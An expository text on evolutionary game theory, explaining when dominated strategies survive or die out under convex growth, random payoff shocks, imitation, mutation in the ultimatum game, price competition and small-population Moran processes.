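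With a concave function, such as the logarithm or the square root, each additional unit of food brings less growth than the one before, so T gains less from a good period than it loses in a bad one. With a convex function, such as the square, each unit brings more, and the good periods more than make up for the bad ones. A linear function counts as both concave and convex. *Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies* compares this to attitudes towards risk. Someone with a concave utility function may prefer a safe payment to a gamble with a higher average, much as concave growth can favour M over T and B.

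In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) showed that the elimination of strategies dominated by a mixture depends on convexity. They call a rule convex monotonic if any mixture that earns more than a single strategy also has a higher growth rate, where a mixture's growth rate is the weighted average of its strategies' growth rates. When a strategy's growth depends only on its own payoff, this requires *f* to be increasing and convex.

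To see why this is sufficient, suppose that a mixture with probabilities *p*ᵢ dominates strategy *j*. Then

$$\sum_i p_i f(F_i)\;\ge\; f\Bigl(\sum_i p_iF_i\Bigr)\;>\;f(F_j)$$

The first inequality is the definition of convexity, applied to the payoffs in the mixture. The second holds because the mixture earns more than *j* and *f* is increasing. The strategies in the mixture therefore grow faster on average than *j* in every population state. The rest of the proof is the same as for the replicator equation, including for later rounds of elimination.

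Convexity is nearly necessary because any failure of it lets us build a game like the one with the plants. If a continuous *f* is not convex, there are two payoffs *a* and *b* whose average growth is lower than the growth from their average payoff:

$$\frac{f(a)+f(b)}{2}<f\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)$$

Because *f* is continuous, the inequality still holds if we reduce the payoff on the right by a small enough ε. Let T alternate between earning *a* and *b*, let B earn *b* when T earns *a* and *a* when T earns *b*, and let M earn the average of *a* and *b* minus ε in every period. The half-and-half mixture of T and B dominates M, but M grows faster than both T and B and takes over.

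Hofbauer and Weibull call the condition only "essentially necessary". The converse covers rules under which a strategy's growth depends on its own current payoff, and it implies that a dominated strategy survives in some games, not in all. If payoffs never fluctuate much, the dominated strategy may still die out under a slightly concave *f*.

They also used no outside source of fluctuation. Their game has the same form as Dekel and Scotchmer's, with a fourth strategy that earns slightly more than a draw against Rock, Paper and Scissors. Under the replicator equation, the population settles at the equilibrium and the fourth strategy dies out. But if *f* is not convex, we can choose payoffs so that a draw brings more growth than the average of a win and a loss, even though it brings less food. Populations that start near a certain cycle, close to the edge, then move toward it, and the fourth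 strategy survives on it.

Dekel and Scotchmer's payoffs meet this condition if growth is the square root of food. A draw then gives growth of 1, while a win and a loss average (√2.35 + 0)/2, or about 0.77. D can therefore survive in continuous time too, at least in populations that start near the cycle.

Strategies dominated by mixtures also die out with separate generations under some rules for turning payoffs into offspring. Viossat showed that a rule eliminates these strategies in all games exactly when the logarithm of the number of offspring is an increasing, convex function of the payoff. If a plant with payoff *u* had e*ᵘ* offspring, for example, T and B would multiply by e⁴ over two years and M by e³·⁶, so M would die out. The original example doesn't meet this condition because offspring are proportional to payoff, which makes their logarithm concave.

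Some imitation rules are convex monotonic, so the theorem applies to learning as well as reproduction. *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies* (Bernergård and Mohlin, 2017) later gave additional conditions under which these rules also select against strategies removed by repeatedly deleting weakly dominated ones.

But strictly convex growth can favour fluctuating strategies too much. Suppose M earns 2.2 in every period, so it now dominates the half-and-half mixture of T and B. If growth is the square of food, T and B each still grow at 5 on average, while M grows at only 4.84. M dies out and T and B persist, although a rational player would always choose M over an even chance of T or B. Eliminating strategies dominated by a single strategy does not rule out this result, because T and B each beat M in one kind of period, so M dominates neither alone. Viossat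 proved that concave growth prevents it by driving out at least one strategy in any mixture that a single strategy dominates. Only linear growth, as in the replicator equation, avoids both problems in every game.

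## Random shocks to payoffs

The steady plant M gained on T and B because their payoffs fluctuated. But neither T nor B alone dominated M, and M lost its advantage when the steps between generations were smaller. Random shocks that hit all users of a strategy at once can have a stronger effect. They can make the strategy lose to one that earns less on average against every opponent, even in continuous time.

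### Shocks that everyone shares

Squirrels that store many nuts are more likely to survive a long winter than those that store few, but they are more exposed to predators while gathering them. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, use this example to explain why it matters whether a shock is shared. If each squirrel had its own good or bad luck, the luck would nearly cancel out in a large population, and the ordinary replicator equation would apply. But a harsh winter favours storing many nuts across the whole population, so its effect doesn't cancel out. Cabrales (2000), in *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, gives economic examples, such as a change in demand or a new law that makes some strategies more expensive.

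Fudenberg and Harris added shared shocks to the replicator model in 1992. Let *N*ᵢ be the number of individuals using strategy *i*. In a short time d*t*, this number changes by

$$dN_i=N_i\,\bigl[F_i(x)\,dt+s_i\,dW_i\bigr]$$

Here d*W*ᵢ is a random shock with an average of zero and a variance of d*t*, independent of earlier shocks and of shocks to other strategies, and *s*ᵢ is the size of the shocks to strategy *i*. Converting numbers into shares gives the stochastic replicator equation:

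$$dx_i=x_i\bigl[F_i-\bar F\bigr]dt+x_i\Bigl[s_i\,dW_i-\sum_k s_kx_k\,dW_k\Bigr]-x_i\Bigl[s_i^2x_i-\sum_k s_k^2x_k^2\Bigr]dt$$

The first term is the ordinary replicator equation, and the second is the shock to strategy *i* minus the average shock. The third is a correction, needed because a strategy's share is a ratio of two fluctuating numbers.

### Why shocks slow growth

The effect on growth is easier to see if time is divided into short steps of length *h*, and the shock in each step is +*s*√*h* or −*s*√*h* with equal probability. Each shock then has a variance of *s*²*h*. The variances of independent shocks add up, so the 1/*h* shocks in one unit of time have a total variance of *s*², however short the steps are.

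If the strategy's payoff is *a*, its numbers multiply by 1 + *ah* + *s*√*h* in a good step and by 1 + *ah* − *s*√*h* in a bad one. Over one good step and one bad step, they multiply by

$$(1+ah+s\sqrt h)(1+ah-s\sqrt h)=(1+ah)^2-s^2h\approx 1+2\left(a-\frac{s^2}{2}\right)h$$

Two steps of steady growth at rate *g* would multiply them by about 1 + 2*gh*. The strategy therefore grows as if its payoff were *a* − *s*²/2. The same loss from multiplication slowed the growth of T and B.

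The counts of good and bad steps usually differ, but the difference matters less over time compared with steady growth. After time *t*, it typically shifts the logarithm of the numbers by about *s*√*t*, while steady growth adds (*a* − *s*²/2)*t*. Unlike in the plant example, shorter steps do not remove the loss, because the square of each shock shrinks only as fast as the payoff earned in a step.

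Subtracting one strategy's log growth from another's gives

$$d\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j}=\Bigl[F_i-F_j-\tfrac12\bigl(s_i^2-s_j^2\bigr)\Bigr]dt+s_i\,dW_i-s_j\,dW_j$$

Without shocks, this reduces to the earlier equation, under which dominated strategies die out. With shocks, if *i* dominates *j* by a constant payoff gap, *j* outcompetes *i* when the variance of *i*'s shocks exceeds that of *j*'s by more than twice the gap. If the gap changes with the population state, *j* is sure to outcompete *i* when the variance of *i*'s shocks exceeds that of *j*'s by more than twice the largest gap.

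### A gap of 0.1

Suppose the dominating strategy always has a payoff of 0.3 and a shock size of 0.6, and the dominated one always has a payoff of 0.2 and a shock size of 0.2. Half the variance is 0.18 for the first and 0.02 for the second. Subtracting this from the payoff gives long-run growth of 0.12 for the dominating strategy and 0.18 for the dominated one, so the dominated strategy takes over.

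The table follows two groups that start with equal numbers.

| Time | Expected number of dominating users divided by expected number of dominated users | Median ratio of dominated to dominating users | Chance that the dominated strategy is more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 62% |
| 100 | 22,000 | 400 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 99.9% |

The second and third columns are both correct, though they seem to contradict each other. The dominating strategy's expected number grows faster because a few extremely lucky histories greatly raise the average. In almost every other history, the strategy becomes a tiny part of the population. Mertikopoulos and Viossat compare this to a gambler who keeps making favourable but risky bets and is still almost certain to be ruined.

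A shock size of 0.6 is large. In a typical good unit of time, the numbers end up about 1.8 times as high as their trend, and in a typical bad one about 0.55 times as high. Even if the dominated strategy had no shocks, the dominating one would need a shock size above 0.45 to lose with a gap of 0.1, but 0.14 would be enough with a gap of 0.01. The required shock size grows with the square root of the gap, so shocks overturn narrow dominance more easily than wide dominance.

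### How much noise elimination can tolerate

Fudenberg and Harris analysed games with two strategies. Cabrales extended the model to any finite number of players and strategies and proved that, if there is no mutation and all the shocks are small enough, every strategy that iterated elimination deletes dies out with probability one. The smaller the margin of dominance, the smaller the shocks must be. For the first round of elimination, the proof works if 4*ds*² is below the margin, where *s* is the largest shock size and *d* is the number of independent sources of shocks. With a margin of 0.1 and two sources, every shock size must be below about 0.11 to meet this condition.

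With mutation, a deleted strategy can occasionally become common again. Mutation keeps the strategy's share from falling very low, so a lucky streak of ordinary length can raise it. This happens less often as mutation becomes rarer.

Cabrales's limit is stricter than it needs to be when the shocks to different strategies are independent. Imhof (2005), in *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics*, proved that a strategy *k* dominated by a mixture with probabilities *p*ᵢ dies out if

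$$\frac12\Bigl(\sum_i p_i s_i^2-s_k^2\Bigr)<\text{margin of dominance}$$

When all strategies have the same shock size, the left-hand side is zero, so strictly dominated strategies die out however large the shocks are, though this may take a long time. If two strategies start equally common, with a payoff gap of 0.1 and shock sizes of 0.6 for both, the dominated one still has a 12 percent chance of being more common at time 100. Without shocks, it would by then have one user for every 22,000 users of the other strategy. Imhof's condition covers only the first round of elimination. It also shows that noise can help elimination, because a weakly dominated strategy, which can persist under the ordinary replicator equation, dies out if its shocks are larger than those of every other strategy.

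Imhof applies the condition to the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation takes over if the payoff shocks to defection are much larger than those to cooperation. Imhof finds this reasonable because everyone earns more when all cooperate than when all defect. But the condition depends only on the shocks and on how much more a defector earns than a cooperator against the same opponent. Cooperation would spread just as well if everyone earned less when all cooperated than when all defected. The example therefore explains why a safer strategy spreads, and in some games that strategy might be the cooperative one.

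*Long-Run Analysis of the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (2012) extends the model to random jumps and gives conditions under which dominated strategies still die out.

### Elimination in an adjusted game

The penalty for noise suggests repairing the method by subtracting half of each strategy's variance from its payoffs before eliminating dominated strategies. Hofbauer and Imhof (2009) proved in *Time averages, recurrence and transience in the stochastic replicator dynamics* that any strategy strictly dominated in this adjusted game dies out with probability one. According to Mertikopoulos and Viossat, strategies deleted in later rounds also die out with probability one.

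The adjusted game can have a different solution from the original. In the earlier game with ε = 0.1, elimination deletes C and then B. If B has a shock size of 0.6 and A and C each have a shock size of 0.2, the adjusted payoffs are as follows.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| **B** | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.82 |
| **C** | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.88 |

C now dominates B by 0.06, so we delete B. Elimination then stops, because A is better against A and C is better against C. Hofbauer and Imhof also proved that if a strategy is the only best reply to itself in the adjusted game, a population that starts close enough to using only that strategy will probably converge to it. This is true of both A and C, so a population that starts with nearly everyone playing C will probably end up playing only C, the first strategy that ordinary elimination deletes.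 Without shocks, C could win only if B was absent, but here B's shocks prevent it from driving C out even when it is present from the start.

### Learners who keep scores

Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2010), in *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations*, put the same kind of shocks into the multiplicative weights algorithm, in which a player's choices depend on a running total, or score, for each strategy. The score of strategy *i* changes by

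$$dU_i=F_i(x)\,dt+s_i\,dW_i$$

Without shocks, learning and reproduction both follow the replicator equation, but with shocks they part ways. The logarithm of the ratio of two strategies' probabilities is the difference between their scores, so

$$d\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j}=(F_i-F_j)\,dt+s_i\,dW_i-s_j\,dW_j$$

The variances no longer appear. If a good shock adds 0.06 to a score and a bad one subtracts 0.06, the score returns to its original value, and so does the probability that depends on it. In the reproduction model, the same shocks multiply population numbers by 1.06 and 0.94, which leaves 99.64 percent of the original.

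With the same payoffs (0.3 and 0.2) and shock sizes (0.6 and 0.2), a player who starts with equal scores has a 31 percent chance of favouring the dominated strategy at time 10. That chance falls to 6 percent at time 100 and to less than one in a million at time 1,000.

Mertikopoulos and Moustakas proved that all strategies deleted by iterated elimination die out with probability one, whatever the size of the shocks. If the game is dominance-solvable, the players converge to its solution. The shocks can also depend on what the players are doing. For example, players may know the payoffs of the strategies they use but have only a vague idea of the payoffs of other strategies.

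Learning faster does not help players identify the better strategy despite the shocks. A player who gives scores twice as much weight doubles the effect of both the payoff gap and the shocks, so the chance of favouring the wrong strategy at a given time stays the same.

This model suits a few players who face the same decision repeatedly and remember how each option has done, such as devices that choose between communication channels with fluctuating interference. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas argue that shocks to population numbers make little sense there, because no population grows or shrinks. The reproduction model suits inherited habits in a changing climate, since a bad winter leaves fewer animals to breed the next year.

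### Copying what works at the moment

People who imitate may respond to current payoffs without keeping a record. Here, Mertikopoulos and Viossat add the shocks directly to the payoffs that people compare. The resulting equation for the shares is the stochastic replicator equation without its third term. Cabrales had derived the same equation by assuming that people abandon a strategy when its payoff falls below a fixed standard and then copy someone at random.

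If all strategies have the same average payoff and all are subject to shocks, one eventually takes over. Each strategy's chance of taking over equals its initial share, however large its own shocks are, so noise does not favour the steadier strategy. Shocks multiply a rare strategy's share by factors above and below one, so equal numbers of good and bad shocks make it rarer still, even if it is the steadier one.

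A dominated strategy is certain to die out if the payoff gap is always greater than half the *sum* of the two variances. With shock sizes of 0.6 and 0.2, half the sum of the variances is 0.2, so a gap of 0.1 is too small. If both strategies start with half of the population, the equation gives the dominated one about an 18 percent chance of taking over. If it starts with 90 percent, its chance is about 60 percent. Swapping the two strategies' shock sizes would not change these chances, whereas under reproduction the swap would make the dominated strategy die out.

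Equal shocks cancel out under reproduction, but under imitation they can still let the dominated strategy win, because a run of luck can make the better strategy too rare to recover. The imitation model would suit commuters who switch to whichever route a colleague found quick that morning. If they instead compared total travel times since they began commuting, the shocks would average out. Mertikopoulos and Viossat proved that dominated strategies would then die out at any noise level.

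### How to measure the payoff

In all three models, one strategy dominates the other only on average. In the worked example under reproduction, when the steps are very short, the dominating strategy does worse than the dominated one in about half of the steps. This makes the result less surprising than the survival of the inferior copy of Scissors, which earns less than Scissors at every moment.

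The penalty for noise also depends on how we define the average payoff. Hofbauer and Imhof point out that the Stratonovich equation, another standard way of writing random growth, has no penalty, so elimination works with the original payoffs. This equation can be the better choice when shocks last for a short time instead of being independent from one moment to the next. Its payoff is the average growth of the logarithm of the numbers, which already includes the loss from fluctuations. If the payoffs of 0.3 and 0.2 were measured this way, the dominating strategy would win despite its larger shocks. A biologist needs to subtract half the variance before looking for dominated strategies only if the payoffs come from averaging the growth in numbers over many short periods.

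## The ultimatum game and weak dominance

In several of the models so far, a dominated strategy could survive only if it was dominated by a small enough margin. A weakly dominated strategy has a margin of zero and can survive even under the replicator equation, which has no searching, biased copying or random shocks.

The standard example is the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) reduces the game to two strategies for each player. The proposer offers either an even split or a low amount. The responder always accepts the even split, and either accepts or rejects the low offer. The proposer's payoff comes first in the table.

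| | accepts everything | rejects low offers |
|---|---|---|
| **even split** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **low offer** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Rejecting lowers the responder's payoff by 1 if the offer is low and doesn't change it if the offer is even, so accepting weakly dominates rejecting. No strategy is strictly dominated, but if we delete weakly dominated strategies, we delete rejecting first. A low offer then earns the proposer 3 instead of 2, so we delete the even split. Elimination predicts that proposers make low offers and responders accept them.

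Even splits are also a Nash equilibrium if at least a third of responders would reject a low offer, since a low offer then earns the proposer at most 2 on average. Game theorists usually dismiss this equilibrium because it relies on a threat that responders would hurt themselves by carrying out. They prefer the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best reply even in situations that never arise. In this game, eliminating weakly dominated strategies predicts the same outcome as subgame perfection.

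### Two populations

Suppose that proposers and responders come from separate large populations. Let *l* be the share of proposers who make low offers and *r* the share of responders who reject them. A low offer earns 3(1 − *r*) on average and an even split earns 2, so the low offer's lead is 1 − 3*r*. Responders who accept everything earn *l* more than those who reject low offers. The replicator equations are therefore

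$$\dot l=l(1-l)(1-3r),\qquad \dot r=-r(1-r)\,l$$

Rejecters always become rarer relative to accepters, as under strict dominance. Low offers become less common while more than a third of responders reject them, and spread once fewer than a third do. The result depends on whether low offers disappear before the share of rejecters falls below a third.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

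$$\frac{1-3r}{r(1-r)}\,dr=-\frac{dl}{1-l}$$

The fraction on the left equals 1/*r* − 2/(1 − *r*), so integrating both sides shows that

$$\frac{r(1-r)^2}{1-l}$$

stays constant. Suppose that 60 percent of responders reject low offers at first and 10 percent of proposers make them. The constant is then 0.6 × 0.16/0.9, or about 0.107. When low offers have vanished, *r*(1 − *r*)² must equal this number, which gives *r* ≈ 0.57. Rejecting has lost only 3 percentage points and will lose no more.

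If half of the proposers make low offers at first, the constant is 0.192. Low offers could vanish only if *r*(1 − *r*)² reached that value, but its maximum is 4/27, or about 0.148, at *r* = 1/3. The share of proposers making low offers falls from 50 percent to about 23 percent, by which time only a third of responders still reject them. Low offers then spread to all proposers, and the rejecters die out, as elimination predicts.

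If the starting share of rejecters, *r*, is above a third, low offers disappear when their starting share is below 1 − (27/4)*r*(1 − *r*)². The last column of the table shows how this limit changes if proposers learn twice as fast as responders.

| Responders who reject at the start | Low offers vanish if they start below | Limit if proposers learn twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 6% |
| 50% | 16% | 29% |
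| 60% | 35% | 58% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

When proposers and responders adapt at the same speed, exactly a third of all possible combinations of starting shares lead to even splits. If proposers adapt faster, they give up low offers before many rejecters have changed their minds, so a population that starts with 60 percent rejecters and 50 percent low offers would also end up with even splits.

### Why the rejecters stop declining

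The logarithm of the ratio of rejecters to accepters falls at a rate of *l*, the share of low offers. Unlike under strict dominance, this rate can drop to zero, because rejecters make low offers unprofitable. In the first example, low offers die out exponentially, and the integral of their share over all future time is only about 0.14. The ratio of rejecters to accepters therefore falls by a factor of e^0.14, from 1.5 to 1.3.

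Weak dominance is more effective at eliminating a strategy when the opponents against which that strategy earns less belong to its own population. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that under the replicator equation for one population, a weakly dominated strategy dies out if the strategy that dominates it does strictly better against at least one of the two. In the first table, for example, B still eliminates C if C's payoff against itself is 6. B earns 1 more than C against B, and B's share never falls relative to C's. As long as C is common, B is therefore common enough to keep driving C out. In the ultimatum game, however, responders never meet each other, so the low offers against which rejecters earn less can disappear while the rejecters remain.

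The even-split outcome is less secure if low offers occasionally reappear. Suppose that after they vanish in the first example, 1 percent of proposers try them again. The share of responders who reject low offers falls by about a third of a percentage point before those offers vanish again. After 32 such episodes, rejecters still make up more than a third of responders, but the thirty-third brings the population to the outcome that elimination predicts. This assumes that nothing replaces the lost rejecters between episodes.

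### Small but persistent mutation

Gale and colleagues therefore let both populations keep mutating. In their account, people play many different games and sometimes learn a habit suited to the wrong one. Proposers do this at a small rate *m*ₚ and responders at a small rate *m*ᵣ, and those who do are equally likely to pick either strategy. Apart from factors close to 1, the equations become

$$\dot l=l(1-l)(1-3r)+m_P\left(\tfrac12-l\right)$$

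$$\dot r=-r(1-r)\,l+m_R\left(\tfrac12-r\right)$$

Mutation among proposers produces low offers, and selection then acts against responders who reject them. Mutation among responders pushes the share of rejecters towards one half, and at that share proposers do best by offering an even split.

When low offers are rare, the first equation settles at *l* ≈ *m*ₚ/(2(3*r* − 1)). Putting this into the second equation shows that the two pressures on rejecters balance when

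$$\frac{m_R}{m_P}=\frac{r(1-r)}{(3r-1)(1-2r)}$$

Between *r* = 1/3 and *r* = 1/2, the right-hand side is never less than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If responders mutate less than 5.8 times as often as proposers, no balance is possible, and the population eventually reaches the predicted outcome from any starting point. Above that threshold, there is also a stable state in which nearly all offers are even and between 41 and 50 percent of responders would reject a low offer. When responders mutate 10 times as often as proposers, for example, about 47 percent would.

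Only the ratio of the two mutation rates matters, so the weakly dominated strategy can survive even when both rates are tiny. Rarer mutation produces fewer new rejecters, but also fewer of the low offers that would eliminate them.

Gale and colleagues argue that responders should make more mistakes because they have less to lose. When 47 percent of responders reject low offers, a proposer who makes one loses about 0.4 on average. A responder who would reject low offers loses almost nothing, because hardly anyone makes them. To include this in the model, Gale and colleagues set each population's mutation rate to

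$$m=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\Delta}$$

where Δ is the difference in average payoff between its best and worst strategies. The constant β is the rate when nothing is at stake, and a smaller α makes people respond more strongly to the stakes. If α is small enough, the even-split outcome remains stable as β goes to zero. As α also goes to zero, the share of rejecters in that outcome approaches one half.

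The result also depends on how responders behave when they make a mistake, and on the payoffs. If mistaken responders rejected low offers less than a third of the time, mutation could not keep rejecters above a third of responders, however often responders made mistakes. If an accepted low offer earned the proposer 5 instead of 3, it would earn 2.5 on average against an even mix of responders, more than the even split would earn. The population would then reach the predicted outcome at any ratio of mutation rates, unless mistaken responders mostly rejected low offers.

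### Dividing forty units

Gale and colleagues also simulated a game with 40 units to divide. Proposers could offer any whole number from 1 to 40, and each responder had a minimum acceptable offer. Elimination predicts an offer of 1, which the responder accepts. But when all strategies were equally common at the start, the ordinary replicator equation led to an offer of 9, a little over a fifth of the total.

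With mutation, the most common final offer again depended on the ratio of the two rates.

| Responders' mutation rate relative to proposers' | Most common final offer |
|---|---|
| One hundredth or less | 1 |
| One tenth | 2 or 3 |
| Equal | 7 |
| Ten times or more | 9 |

Equal mutation rates sustained offers well above the minimum here, although they were not enough to sustain even splits in the two-offer game. When the mutation rates depended on the stakes, the final offer was 9 for all 16 combinations of α and β that Gale and colleagues tried, even though responders mutated only about 2 to 3.5 times as often as proposers.

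Responders had many different minimums at the end. Some would have accepted an offer of 1, but enough insisted on 9 to make a lower offer unprofitable. Almost no one rejected an offer, so those who insisted on 9 lost almost nothing.

Gale and colleagues ran another 1,600 simulations in which all proposers began with the same offer and all responders with the same minimum. For one choice of α and β, the final offer was 10 in nearly every case where the initial offer and minimum were both at least 10. But when responders began with a minimum of 1, the final offer was 1, as elimination predicts. The final offer also fell when mistaken responders were more likely to accept very low offers. Making up to 95 percent of mistaken players choose an even split hardly changed the result, because responders who insisted on half earned too little for their strategy to spread.

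Gale and colleagues warn against reading much into the 20 percent figure, because other assumptions give other numbers. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* reports a similar finding by Seymour, whose model with mutation could also end far from the subgame-perfect outcome, depending on the mutation's form and intensity.

Elimination could mispredict behavior for some time even where it predicted the final outcome correctly. With mutation rates of 1 percent for proposers and 0.01 percent for responders, almost all proposers were offering 9 after each person had reconsidered about 12 times on average, and offers fell to 1 only later. An experiment with a dozen rounds could therefore end while the population was still near an outcome it would eventually leave.

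### Comparison with experiments

In the first ultimatum experiment, in 1982, the most common offer was half, and later experiments found similar behaviour. Many researchers explain this by a preference for fairness. Gale and colleagues instead suggest that people arrive with habits from everyday bargaining, where rejecting a poor offer can build a reputation for toughness or leave time to find a better deal. Learning then puts too little pressure on these habits to remove them.

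Rejecting a low offer can be worthwhile when the same two players meet repeatedly, because the responder may get a better offer next time. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) model such pairs, who react to each other's past actions. They find that fair behaviour can resist unfair mutants, although the strategies that sustain it depend on how long the interaction lasts.

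The one-shot model does not by itself explain offers of half, since offers in its simulations ended near a fifth. It also predicts almost no rejections once play has settled, but in experiments rejections often continue into the later rounds. Gale and colleagues attribute this to experiments ending too soon. They acknowledge that defenders of either their theory or fairness theories have plenty of room to explain away awkward data.

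The best-shot game provides a better test. Two players benefit from a public good that only one of them needs to pay for. If the first player pays, that player earns 0.4 and the second earns 3.7. If the first refuses, the second can pay, which reverses these payoffs, or also refuse, which leaves both with nothing. The second player's refusal is weakly dominated, like rejecting a low offer. But the first player will pay only if at least 89 percent of second players would respond to a refusal by refusing too. Mutation towards an even mix cannot keep the share that high, so the model predicts that the first player will refuse and the second will pay. Prasnikar and Roth's best-shot experiments were consistent with this prediction, while their ultimatum experiments did not end near the subgame-perfect outcome. The model thus accounts for the difference between the two games without assuming a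 taste for fairness, though Prasnikar and Roth thought that fairness mattered and that strategic incentives overwhelmed it in the best-shot game.

### Sensitivity to small payoff differences

Rejecters survive mutation in this model because responders react weakly to small losses. If everyone who reconsidered switched to the exact best reply, even a few low offers would make them all accept. Kuzmics (2011), in *On the elimination of dominated strategies in stochastic models of evolution*, analysed rules between these extremes, under which people move towards best replies at a speed that depends on how much they would gain. Kuzmics proved that such a rule eliminates every weakly dominated strategy in every game with a given number of players if and only if its speed is sensitive enough to small gains. The required sensitivity depends on the number of players.

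A rough calculation shows why there is a cut-off. Suppose mutation keeps the share of low offers at 0.0001, so that rejecters would gain 0.0001 by accepting, and responders also mutate at a rate of 0.0001. If rejecters switch at a rate equal to their gain, they switch only about as fast as mutation adds new ones, and many remain. If they switch at a rate equal to the square root of their gain, the rate is 0.01, a hundred times the mutation rate, and almost none remain. This ratio grows without limit as mutation becomes rarer. In a three-player game, however, a strategy may do worse than an alternative only when both opponents mutate at once. The expected gain from abandoning it is then about 0.0001², so even the square-root rule gives a switching rate of about 0.0001, which is too slow to eliminate the strategy.

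Another possible remedy is a longer memory. Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2012), in *Higher Order Game Dynamics*, studied people who imitate strategies according to their total payoffs since the start instead of their current payoffs. In the two-offer game, the ratio of rejecters to accepters then changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=-\int_0^t l(s)\,ds$$

The integral never decreases, even if low offers disappear. Once it reaches 0.1, for example, the ratio falls by at least about 10 percent per unit of time from then on. The rejecters die out, low offers return, and the population reaches the predicted outcome, if people start without a bias towards either strategy.

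Laraki and Mertikopoulos proved that this rule eliminates all weakly dominated strategies in the original game and then, round by round, any that are strictly dominated among those that remain. It need not eliminate strategies that become weakly dominated only later, because they may already have built up a large lead while playing against opponents who have since disappeared. Dekel and Fudenberg had earlier justified the same procedure for rational players who are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs. Kuzmics's *Noisy evolution in normal form games* also arrives at it, for populations so large that many people mutate even though each one rarely does.

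### When repeated weak dominance works

In some games, even ordinary imitation eliminates weakly dominated strategies over several rounds. Bernergård and Mohlin give conditions for this, which they apply in the published version of their paper (2019) to first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and to Bertrand duopolies, where two firms compete on price. Their working paper also covers finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas and games in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess.

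A price-setting game illustrates why competition of this kind can favour elimination. Firms from a single population meet in pairs and each charge 1, 2 or 3 for the same product, which costs nothing to make. The firm with the lower price gets the only customer, and firms with equal prices split the sale equally.

| | against 3 | against 2 | against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price 3** | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
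| **Price 2** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Price 1** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Price 2 weakly dominates price 3. Once we delete price 3, price 1 weakly dominates price 2, because the two earn the same against price 2 but price 1 earns more against price 1. Elimination therefore leaves only price 1, although everyone charging 2 is also a Nash equilibrium.

Under the replicator equation, price 1 takes over from any starting population that includes all three prices. Price 3 dies out because price 2 earns more than price 3 against both price 2 and price 3. Once price 3 is gone, price 1's payoff advantage over price 2 equals half of price 1's share of the population, so the advantage grows as price 1 spreads. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the payoff advantage of accepting over rejecting shrinks as proposers stop making low offers.

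The takeover can still be slow. If 1 percent of firms charge 1 and the rest charge 2, the lead is only 0.005, and price 1 takes about 205 units of time to reach half of the population. With a constant lead of 0.5, it would take about 9.

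## A dominated strategy in a small population

Most of the equations so far describe populations so large that no single individual affects the averages. In a small population, two further effects can help a dominated strategy. First, individuals don't play against themselves, so users of different strategies face slightly different opponents. A strategy can then spread by hurting others more than it hurts its own users. Second, chance has a larger effect and can be enough on its own to make a strategy spread.

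### The Moran process

The standard model of a small population is the Moran process, which Patrick Moran introduced in 1958 for genetics. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) adapted it to games. The population always has *N* members, and each step works as follows.

1. Everyone plays against everyone else, and each individual's average payoff is its fitness.
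2. One individual reproduces. Each individual's chance of being the parent is proportional to its fitness.
3. The offspring uses its parent's strategy and replaces a member of the population picked at random.

Suppose a population of 10 has four A players with a fitness of 2 and six B players with a fitness of 3. The total fitness is 26, and the A players account for 8 of it. An A player therefore reproduces with probability 8/26, and the offspring replaces a B player with probability 6/10, so the number of A players rises with probability 0.18. It falls with probability (18/26) × (4/10), or 0.28, and otherwise stays the same. A rise is exactly two thirds as likely as a fall, which is the ratio of the two fitnesses. This holds whatever the shares are, because a change in either direction requires one player of each kind.

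Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population, which is called fixation. The process can also describe imitation. In *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006) imagine that one person at a time reconsiders their strategy. The probability that they pick a given strategy equals its users' share of the population's total payoff.

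### Gaining by hurting others

In the following game, *d* is a small positive number.

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 − *d* | 4 |
| **B** | 3 | 4 + *d* |

B earns *d* more than A against either opponent, so B strictly dominates A. A dies out under the replicator equation.

Now compare one A player with one B player in a population of *N*. They have the same *N* − 2 other opponents, and the B player earns *d* more against each of them. But they also play each other, and in that game the A player earns 4 and the B player earns 3. Averaging over *N* − 1 opponents gives

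$$f_A-f_B=\frac{1-d\,(N-2)}{N-1}$$

A therefore has the higher fitness whenever

$$N<2+\frac1d$$

The limit is 4 for *d* = 0.5, 12 for *d* = 0.1 and 102 for *d* = 0.01. At the limit, the two strategies have equal fitness. The number of A players doesn't appear in the formula, so below the limit A does better at every mix of the two strategies.

A player who switches from B to A loses *d* against each opponent, but lowers each opponent's payoff by 1 + *d*. In a small enough population, the switch therefore lowers everyone else's average payoff by more than the player's own. Biologists call such behaviour spite, and Taylor and colleagues credit W. D. Hamilton with pointing out in 1971 that it can be advantageous in small groups. Everyone is worse off if A replaces B, since each player earns 3 − *d* in a population of A players and 4 + *d* in a population of B players.

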